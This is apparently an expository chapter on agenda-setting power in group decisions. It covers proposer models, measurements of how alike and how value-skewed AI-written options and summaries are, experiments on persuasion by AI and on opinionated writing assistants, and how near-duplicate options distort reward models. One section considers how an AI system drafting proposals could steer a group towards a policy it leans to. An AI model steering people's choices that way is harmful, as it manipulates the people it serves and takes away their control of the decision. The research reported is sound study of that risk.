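Voters who look ahead are harder to steer. Suppose the proposer in the four-policy example announces in advance that she will offer y, then x, then w, and can't change the list. The voters can work out that w would beat x in the last vote but lose to y. A vote for x in the second round is therefore effectively a vote for w. The majority that prefers y to w votes down x, then w, and the group ends up with y.

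Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that a proposer with a fixed list can get from such voters her favourite among the policies that the default doesn't cover. Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B. In the example, z covers w, because z beats w and so does y, the only policy that beats z. But z doesn't cover x, because y beats z but loses to x.

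She can therefore get x but not w. To get x, she lists x first and y second. If x passes, it then beats y. If x fails, y beats z in the second round. The voters are in effect choosing between x and y, so x wins, even though a majority prefers z to x.

### When each proposal can depend on the last vote

Most real proposers don't have to announce a list in advance. A committee chair can see how a vote goes and then decide what to offer next. That flexibility might help her, but it also keeps her from making binding promises or threats about what she will do later, and voters know this. Ali and colleagues asked which effect is larger. In their model, the number of rounds is limited, voters foresee everything, and the proposer chooses each proposal only when she makes it.

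The solution works backward from the last round, in which the proposer offers her favourite among the policies that would beat the current default. If the default is z, she offers y, and if it is y, she offers x. If the default is x, both w and z would beat it, and she offers w. The table gives the final result for each default and number of rounds remaining.

| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
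|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

With three rounds and an initial default of z, the voting goes like this:

1. The proposer offers y. If it passes, the default is y with two rounds left, which leads to w. If it fails, the default is still z with two rounds left, which leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y, even though it is voter 1's least favourite policy.
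2. She offers x against y. If x passes, it will lose to w in the last round. If it fails, she will offer x again and it will win. Voters 1 and 3 again want w rather than x, so they vote for x now, although voter 3 likes it least.
3. She offers w against x, and voters 1 and 3 approve it.

The sequence of proposals is the same one that worked on myopic voters, but these voters aren't making a mistake, since each votes for the better of the two outcomes that can actually follow.

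All the voters prefer z to w, but a promise to reject everything and keep z would have to bind voters 2 and 3, who will want to break it in the last round. If z is still in place then, the proposer will offer y, and they will accept it. Voter 1, who ranks y last, can see this coming. Ali and colleagues leave open how much power a proposer would lose if voters formed blocs that she couldn't play off against each other.

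The example works because it satisfies a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every policy other than the proposer's favourite, there must be another policy that both she and a majority strictly prefer to it. If there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, the proposer gets her favourite from every initial default if and only if this condition holds and there are enough rounds. One fewer round than the number of policies is always enough, so four policies need at most three rounds. The voting rule needn't be simple majority, as long as the matching condition holds for the rule in use. The result is the same whether an accepted proposal ends the debate or becomes the new default.

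The proposer needs only a simple strategy. In each round, she can offer the policy she likes best among those that would beat the current default in a straight vote, as if that round were the last. Voters do almost all the planning in the model, but it doesn't protect them from her power.

If the condition fails, the proposer may be unable to get the option she wants. Ali and colleagues change the majority's preferences in the example so that x beats both z and w. The proposer prefers w to x, but no majority will vote to move from x to w. Starting from z, she ends up with x however many rounds there are. She could do better if she could commit to offering w first and y second, because voters would then accept w to avoid y. But once w had failed, she would rather offer x than y. The voters know that, so they don't believe the threat.

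### How often is the condition met?

If majority preferences have no cycles, some option beats all the others. The condition then holds only if that option is the proposer's favourite. In the first section's 21-voter example, a proposer who had to start from the Condorcet winner, C, could not move the group away from it.

Cycles are normal when a decision has several dimensions, such as the level of a tax, who pays it and what it funds. Ali and colleagues represent each policy as a point in space and assume that everyone prefers points closer to their own ideal. With three or more dimensions, the condition holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points, even if the voters nearly agree with each other and the proposer wants something far from what any of them want.

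The proof starts from any policy other than the proposer's ideal. Some small changes to that policy leave her almost as well off, and because the voters' ideals lie in different directions, a majority prefers at least one of these changes. The proposer combines that change with a move towards her own ideal, small enough that the majority still gains. She can then repeat the process from the new policy with a different majority. In a fixed-agenda model, by contrast, McKelvey found in 1986 that the proposer can reach only policies near the default, and that their distance from it shrinks to zero as voters' ideals converge.

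The condition also holds whenever the group is dividing something valuable, or can add payments to any other decision. Suppose three voters hold 40, 30 and 30 coins, a proposer holds none, and she can propose new divisions in three rounds. If the voters are myopic, she can do the following:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 31 | 31 | 38 |
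| After round 2 | 1 | 32 | 0 | 67 |
| After round 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 97 |

In every round, two voters gain a coin each and the third loses everything. Foresight doesn't help much here either. If the first proposal fails, the proposer has two rounds left and will reach the division in the third row of the table, where voter 1 gets 1 coin and voter 3 gets none. If it passes, voter 1 will get 2 coins and voter 3 will get 1. Voter 1 therefore votes for the first proposal, even though it means giving up 40 coins.

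Ali and colleagues prove that, when coins are finely divisible, the proposer can take everything in three rounds under any rule requiring at most a two-thirds majority. (For continuous choices like this, they add the mild assumption that voters who are indifferent between two outcomes always break the tie the same way.) Under stricter rules she can still take everything, but she needs more rounds. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, the number of rounds is n/(n − q), rounded up, so a rule that needs eight votes out of nine requires nine rounds.

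A proposer can therefore gain by bundling issues. If the group is debating a question with only one or two dimensions, she can satisfy the condition by adding another issue, even one where current policy is exactly what she wants.

These are theorems about idealised groups, and the evidence that real legislatures behave this way is indirect. Ali and colleagues cite studies finding that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. Both findings fit the theory, but they would also fit much weaker proposer power.

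### Limits on the proposer

The proposer's power depends heavily on the number of dimensions. On a single dimension, she can't improve on any policy between the median voter's ideal and her own, because a majority will resist any move towards her. Extra rounds don't help her there. With two dimensions, the condition fails if her ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals surround, which is when one would most want protection from her.

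A veto also protects its holder: a voter whose support every proposal needs can't end up worse off than under the initial default, because they can refuse any step that would lead to a worse outcome for them than refusing. If voter 1 had held a veto in the coin example, the proposer could not have taken those 40 coins, but the voters without a veto could still have lost nearly everything.

A proposer can have too many rounds, because a deadline helps her by making the last offer final. Ali and colleagues compare their results with earlier models in which debate has no fixed end and stops only when the proposer leaves the default alone or loses a vote. Under those rules, the proposer in the four-policy example gets only y when she starts from z. To get x, she would have to convince voters that she would stop there, but once x was in place she would offer w, and it would pass. A majority prefers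 y to w, so the voters refuse to leave y.

In general, adding rounds never hurts a proposer if the number is finite, but with no limit she does no better than with a single round, and sometimes worse. She therefore has a reason to invent deadlines, for example by creating a sense of crisis or by tying her proposal to a decision that can't wait. Voters don't need to know the deadline from the beginning. When the group is dividing something valuable under majority rule, it is enough for them to learn it three rounds before the end.

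Finally, the proposer has to know what will pass. The theorems assume that everyone's preferences are common knowledge, but the Oregon officials didn't have that knowledge, and voters were confused about the default. It also isn't clear what happens when some voters look further ahead than others. The proposer gets her way with fully myopic voters and with fully sophisticated ones, but Ali and colleagues suspect that the outcome for voters in between depends on the details.

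### Does an AI proposer fit the theory?

In some ways an AI system fits these models better than a committee chair does. It can write a new proposal after every vote with almost no effort, and the results of Ali and colleagues depend on the proposer's ability to adapt in this way. It can also run many more rounds than a legislature could fit into a session, which matters because reaching the proposer's ideal may take many small steps. Participants would get tired of voting in every round, but a system that predicts their votes could try out most of the steps without asking them.

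Bundling is almost unavoidable when the options are pieces of text. A paragraph about childcare policy may cover cost, eligibility, who provides the care and how soon it starts, and people vote on the paragraph as a whole. A model that revises the paragraph can give a majority something it wants on one point while changing another. The Habermas Machine's critique round worked roughly this way, though there was only one round and the system was designed to write something the group would endorse.

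The biggest gap between the theory and current systems is that the proposer in these models has a stable ranking of the outcomes and uses all her power to move the group up it, while a language model may have no such ranking. In Du's tests, repeating a prompt sometimes changed the recommendation. If a model's leanings vary from one draft to the next, its successive proposals may not move the group in any particular direction. A consistent lean is more dangerous, and it doesn't require planning. A system that keeps selecting drafts that can win a majority, and breaks near-ties in favour of one kind of policy, is already close to the simple strategy that works in the four-policy example.

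A stable preference could also come from the people who run the system. A ministry that wants a particular reform can instruct a model to look for versions that will pass, and keep the same instruction through every round. The model then drafts these versions with little effort and predicts how people will vote on them.

The theorems also assume that the proposer controls every later proposal, which may not be true either. Voters 1 and 3 accepted y in the first round because they knew who would make the next two offers and what those offers would be. If a participant could reintroduce z after the final vote, it would beat w unanimously. An AI system that drafts a plan, which people then amend themselves or take to a different model, has much less power than one that also writes every amendment. Its first draft may still influence the result, but the theorems no longer guarantee the outcome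 it wants.

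## Do AI-written options omit or favour some views?

Researchers have measured what language models write when they supply the options, and how AI-written text affects the people who read it. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The menu is narrow: its options are too alike.
- The menu is skewed: its options lean towards some views more than the judges do.
- The skew changed a decision: the same people, using the same voting rule, would have chosen something else from a more balanced menu.

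A menu of four nearly identical compromises is narrow, but it isn't skewed if most people's views are close to that compromise. A varied menu can still be skewed. For example, a model might write ten different plans for funding a hospital that all raise taxes, when half the town would rather cut other spending. The skew doesn't change the result if the menu includes the Condorcet winner (the option that would beat every other option, including those left out, in a head-to-head vote) and the town uses a voting rule that always elects it.

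### How alike are AI-written options?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and each other. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as a request for a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. They compared answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for texts with little in common.

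In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also wrote similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answer different requests, so there is no reason to expect them to be alike. Jiang and colleagues call this comparison only a reference for the scale.

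In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took answers from 43 of the same models and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model read the text. The median similarity of these pairs was still 0.70 to 0.72.

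| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues measured them | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |

The first row comes from a test of min-p, a word-sampling method meant to increase variety. Ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same sort of prose, but the models still repeat themselves more than that would explain.

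The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and had a language model label the comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket, and a weaver (13.6%). In the answers from the 43 older models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. So the answers cluster around one idea rather than two. If we drew four answers at random from the newer models, all four would mention a river about 42% of the time (0.805^4).

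Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the spread with an "effective number" of ideas,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. Three equally common ideas give 3, and a single dominant idea gives a number close to 1. The 750 answers had an effective number of 6.23. But 132 of them offered a list of several metaphors instead of one, and most of these came from just five models. Among the answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and 26 of the 37 ideas disappeared. Most of the variety came from models listing several ideas at once.

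There is good evidence that models concentrate on a few ideas, but much less that they do so more than people would, because neither paper has a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one for three requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might well repeat it too. A narrow range of metaphors is also weak evidence that a model would leave out a policy that people want.

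### Which values are missing?

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people directly on values. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using nationally representative samples from the polling company YouGov. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests and picked their favourite of four answers to each. For a request like "I'm struggling with a loss", one person might prefer an answer that draws on their faith, while another might prefer a secular one.

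The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, had selected three of the four answers by hand, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one that was balanced. The fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Most requests concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to "secular-rational" ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

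People's choices varied widely in all five countries. Most people were near the middle of each dimension, but many clearly leaned in each direction. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and a judge based on GPT-4o placed the answers on the same dimensions. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The range of the models' scores covered only 41% of people's scores.

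That 41% may exaggerate the mismatch. Only about 14 of the 20 requests each person saw concerned these two dimensions, so someone choosing at random would often score some way from the middle. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, and if those mistakes were mostly in one direction, they would exaggerate the models' lean. Even so, this is better evidence of skew than a similarity score, because it compares the models with people who might use them and shows which way the models lean.

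The lean also depends on the language. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some wrote more traditional and survival-oriented answers. A proposer that seems balanced in one language may therefore favour some views in another.

### Why drawing more samples may not widen the menu

Developers who collect human preferences usually show people at most four answers, each drawn independently. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four such answers included at least one expressing a given value. On average across the models, only 15% of sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one.

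Suppose every request had the same chance, p, of getting a traditional answer on each draw. Then 1 − (1 − p)^4 = 0.15, which makes p about 4%. Even with 40 draws, there would be only about an 80% chance of getting at least one traditional answer. More samples would help, but people can't read 40 answers to every question, and somebody would have to choose which four to show them.

Alternatively, the model might always give a traditional answer to 15% of requests and never to the rest. The average would be the same, but drawing more samples wouldn't help. Real models are probably somewhere in between, so a developer can't tell from the average how much extra sampling would help.

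Making the model choose its words more randomly isn't a reliable fix either. Zhang and colleagues varied the "temperature", the setting that controls this randomness, and found no consistent relationship with the range of values. A model can vary its wording and still give the same advice. Combining models also does little if they all favour the same views.

Asking one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," did help. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. The models could already write these answers but rarely did so by default. When a model writes the answers together, it can avoid repeating earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of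 the same kind less likely. Similarly, most of the rare metaphors about time came from answers that listed several.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For the first request in each conversation, a model wrote three of the answers together, and the fourth was Llama's default answer.

The method adds the kind of variety that the instruction names, and other kinds may need other instructions. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for more original metaphors, the two wordings they checked most closely cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, and many more answers were impossible to classify. Likewise, a set of policies that reflect different values might still share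 an assumption about the budget.

### What do AI summaries leave out?

Summaries of public comments also work as menus, because officials who read only the summary are unlikely to consider a proposal it leaves out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on comments from people in the United States. To check how the models treated minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes as the minority.

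The researchers trained a judge model on human ratings and used it to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each person's opinion. Every model's summaries scored lower for the minority. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. These gaps are small, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by no more than about 0.1 on the same measure.

The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. For most models, these opinions scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 or 0.002, so the gaps didn't come from group size alone. The two methods mostly picked out different people. Many of those who called themselves a minority held common opinions but expressed them hesitantly,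 while people with unusual opinions often didn't realise they were unusual.

This is only moderate evidence that summaries underrepresent minorities, because the scores come from a judge model rather than from the people whose opinions were summarised. The judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, which is much better than the other models tested but far from perfect. The judge may also be worse at matching hesitant or unusual opinions to a summary, which would create a gap in scores even where the summary was fair.

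AI-written statements don't always underrepresent minorities. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group, but the groups were small and their members could criticise a draft. A model that summarises 1,000 comments in one go has to leave out much more, and people in the minority have no chance to object.

### Can wording shift people's views?

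Several experiments have tested whether one-sided AI text changes people's stated opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one group that social media is good, and for the other that it is bad.

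People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue in their posts that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People accepting suggestions to save effort explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still showed an effect, though a smaller one than those who rushed.

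Their opinions changed too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most people didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 30% of those whose views differed from the suggestions noticed, and only 10% of those whose views matched them.

That study covered one topic and surveyed people soon after they wrote. A larger follow-up, with two experiments and 2,582 people, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to its abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, people's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to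 Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, study author Sterling Williams-Ceci says that part of the motivation was how common such suggestions have become in email, documents and social media.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant showed them a one-sided selection. People can therefore judge every suggestion for themselves and still end up with a lopsided argument. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect. It also used an assistant with built-in opinions, so we don't know how large the effect would be with an ordinary assistant that leans only slightly.

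### Does the order matter?

The placement of a summary can affect readers, as can its wording. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search results, some with an AI-written summary that took a side and some without one. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its position. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to policy support or what people intended to do. The experiment varied the position of a single summary on a page, so it did not measure how much an option gains from being first on a ballot.

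The models that compare options may also have position bias, which means favouring an option because of its place in the prompt. Suppose a model compares policy proposals in pairs and picks the one it reads first when two seem about equally good. If the software always lists the ministry's proposals before the public's, the ministry's proposals win every close comparison. People who later vote on the shortlist can't correct this, because the proposals that lost aren't on it. The search experiment measured the effect of order on people, so developers have to measure position bias separately for each model and task.

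### How persuasive is AI-written text?

The largest effects come from AI systems that researchers told to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

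| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and received bonuses for doing well. Most later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

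The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

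Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But the immediate effect is the one that matters for a group that votes straight after reading the options.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose the position and told the AI to argue for it, so their results don't show that a model favours one option when someone asks it for a neutral list. But they do suggest that it's worth checking how much detail the model gives each option. An option backed by ten specific claims might gain an advantage over one backed by two, even if every claim is true. This remains a guess, because the study tested conversations rather than ballots.

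### When AI-written options serve people better

AI-written options can also be better than the ones people would write themselves. For example, the Habermas Machine did modestly better than human mediators. Those mediators were participants with brief training, and a skilled professional might have done better than they did, but many real groups don't have a professional mediator.

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, many people chose traditional and survival-oriented answers over the model's default. Models had generated these answers too, and the researchers then selected and edited them. Models that produce a one-sided menu can therefore produce a much wider one, provided somebody asks for it and knows which kinds of variety to look for.

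But winning support doesn't prove that an option serves people well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people rated the AI as more informative, empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but they mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. An AI-written proposal might win because it meets more people's needs, or because it is longer and contains more claims. The Habermas Machine's advantage remained when the researchers controlled for length, which makes the second explanation less likely in that case.

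### Has a skewed menu changed a decision?

The clearest test of this claim used an AI judge instead of people. Zhang and colleagues took requests from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and made three sets of menus of answers. The first set used independent samples from one model, and the second used independent samples from 21 models. For the third, one model wrote a varied set of answers together. A GPT-4o judge then picked the answers that best matched a particular value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained models on its choices.

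The judge's aim and the training methods stayed the same throughout. With either set of independent samples, the fine-tuned models matched the chosen value better than the original model only about half the time, so training had barely changed them. With the varied menus, they did so around 70% to 90% of the time. Since only the menu differed, this gap reflects agenda-setting power. The 21-model menus did little better than the one-model menus, which also shows that the extra models added little variety.

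The evidence about people is less direct. Many participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey chose answers that models rarely write by default, so a menu of default answers would have changed what they picked. Persuasion has also changed real decisions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. But the AI did this by arguing for donations, without removing any choices.

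Shifts as large as those Jakesch and colleagues found could decide a close vote. In their unassisted group, 35% said social media is good for society and 33% said it isn't, so a ten-point shift would be enough to decide a vote on the question. This is a calculation from survey answers, though, and participants in the experiment didn't have to make a collective decision.

None of these experiments gave similar groups different AI-written menus and compared what the groups decided. Levine and Plott made that kind of comparison in the 1970s with agendas that people had designed. Researchers could do the same with a language model by having half the groups vote on four proposals sampled independently from the model, and the other half on four that it wrote as a set. Every group would then rank all eight. If groups with the first menu often preferred a proposal they had not been offered, the omission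 would have changed their decision.

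## Can adding or duplicating options change the winner?

A proposer can distort a decision by listing nearly the same option more than once. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% of them prefer, and an Indian one. Someone points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and lists each floor as a separate option. Nobody cares much about the floor, and the 52% split evenly between the two floors. Under plurality voting, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

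### Clones

The economist Nicolaus Tideman defined this problem precisely in 1987. Options are clones of each other if no voter ranks any other option between them, though voters may disagree about which clone is best. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or whether any particular non-clone wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) mention in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that Tideman himself once won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

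Cloning an option can help or hurt it, depending on the voting rule, even when the rule is neutral. Under plurality voting, a neutral rule, clones split their supporters' votes and so hurt each other's chances. Under another neutral rule, which elects whichever option the fewest voters rank last, clones split the last places instead, so copying an option can help it.

Anyone can make a near-copy of a text by changing a few words, whereas political candidates rarely have near-copies. Berker and colleagues point out that AI systems are also easy to nearly copy. For example, Chatbot Arena ranks language models using people's votes, and a developer could enter a second version of a model with slightly different training.

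### How a reward model adds up comparisons

The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. With three options, a voter's favourite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. Ranking options by their average win rate gives the same order. An option's average win rate is the share of voters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

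A reward model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks answers in this order too. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this in 2023, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove a slightly stronger version in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. The standard method picks the scores that make people's observed choices most likely, with a small penalty on large scores. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score no longer helps. For each answer, this means that

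observed average win rate = predicted average win rate + k × score,

where k is a small positive constant that depends on the penalty. Now suppose that answer x has a higher score than answer y. The model then predicts that x does better than y against every answer on the menu, so the right-hand side is larger for x. The observed average win rate of x must therefore be higher as well. The result assumes that each answer has its own adjustable score and that people compare every pair equally often.

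This way of counting is sensitive to copies. Suppose people prefer a to b 40% of the time, a to c 70%, and b to c 55%. We then add an exact copy of c, which ties with c at 50%.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Against the copy of c | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| b | 0.60 | – | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.70 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.45 | – | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

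Option b leads at first, but a leads once a copy of c is added, although nobody's preferences have changed. The copy helps a because a beats c by a larger margin than b does. Option c itself gains nothing and stays in last place.

The new order is hard to defend, because b beats both a and c in head-to-head votes. Most people may even rank b first. For example, these percentages fit a group of 100 people in which 40 rank the options a-c-b, 30 b-a-c, 25 b-c-a and 5 c-b-a, so 55 people rank b first.

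A proposer who wants a to win could also add a flawed copy of a, such as the same text with an obvious mistake. If everyone prefers a to the copy, a gains a full point from being compared with it, while b gains only 0.60. The totals become 2.10 for a and 1.75 for b. The flawed copy counts as a clone under Tideman's definition because everyone ranks it directly below a.

### Giving near-copies less weight

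Exact copies are easy to handle, because developers can merge the data about them. But language models rarely write the same long answer twice, and more often paraphrase it. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define a version of clone independence for near-copies. They represent each answer as a point in space, for example using an embedding, and measure how different two answers are by the distance between their points.

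A method of fitting scores is robust to approximate clones if, for any menu and any tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ, and the scores of the two similar answers differ by at most δ. The definition assumes that the observed win rates match those of the whole population. With less data, we would learn something new about people's preferences from comparisons involving a near-copy, and the scores ought to change.

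The standard fit fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with a population of three types of people (40%, 30% and 30%) whose preferences form a majority cycle. The summed win rates, which here include a tie of each option with itself, are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c changes them to 2.04, 2.14 and 1.91, so b overtakes a. No value of ε is small enough to prevent this, because even a copy at zero distance changes the order.

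Their solution is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer on the menu. This region is the answer's Voronoi cell. The weighted fit then multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both answers in it.

For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the menu has answers at three of its corners. Procaccia and colleagues then add a fourth answer close to the third:

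| Answer's position | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two neighbours together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that one of them had alone. This difference shrinks as the new answer gets closer to the old one.

The weighted fit ranks answers by a weighted average win rate, in which beating an answer from a crowded area counts for less. In the example with a, b and c, suppose each option starts with a third of the weight and the copy of c takes half of c's share. If each option counts as tied with itself, the weighted average is 0.53 for a and 0.55 for b before and after the copying, so b stays ahead.

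Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that people's preferences change only gradually with distance. The flawed copy of a breaks this assumption, because an embedding may place the two texts very close together even though everyone prefers the clean one. If the two texts split a's weight evenly, the weighted average rises to 0.62 for a and stays at 0.55 for b, so adding the copy still makes a win. The weights also give isolated answers a lot of influence. A bizarre answer in an otherwise empty part of the space has a large cell, so beating it adds a lot to an option's weighted average.

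A reward model can rank two near-copies wrongly even when people agree about which one is better. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The "voters" are written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding toxic language. In a construction from Ge and colleagues (2024), one answer beats its near-copy on both principles but gets the lower score. The two answers are so close together that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the model's fit. The weights are largely determined by answers that are further apart, on which the principles conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can also happen with some more flexible formulas, including small neural networks. For the weighted-sum models, they rule it out in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all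 directions evenly and the compared answers are always the same distance apart.

### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested the two fits on answers to the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then played the part of readers with different tastes:

| Share of readers | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
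|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons of these descriptions. They then built a second dataset of the same size, with the same reader tastes, in which the writer could also focus on "restaurants", a near-copy of food.

With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the three topics had roughly the same average score in both datasets.

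A simple calculation gives the same result for the standard fit. If every reader picks the topic they like more, 70% prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food and 60% prefer food to romance. The summed win rates are 1.1 for romance, 1.0 for art and 0.9 for food. Adding restaurants raises art's total by 0.7 but romance's by only 0.4, so art moves ahead by 1.7 to 1.5. Someone who wanted chatbots to talk about art could therefore have made it win by adding more descriptions of restaurants.

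The experiment shows that near-copies can change what a reward model favours, but not how often this happens. It used language models to simulate all the readers and tested only one request. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not split so sharply into topics. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of each pair of answers, whereas each description in the experiment appeared only once. They suggest grouping similar answers, which would give each group more comparisons. Near-copies may well be common in practice, because language models often repeat themselves.

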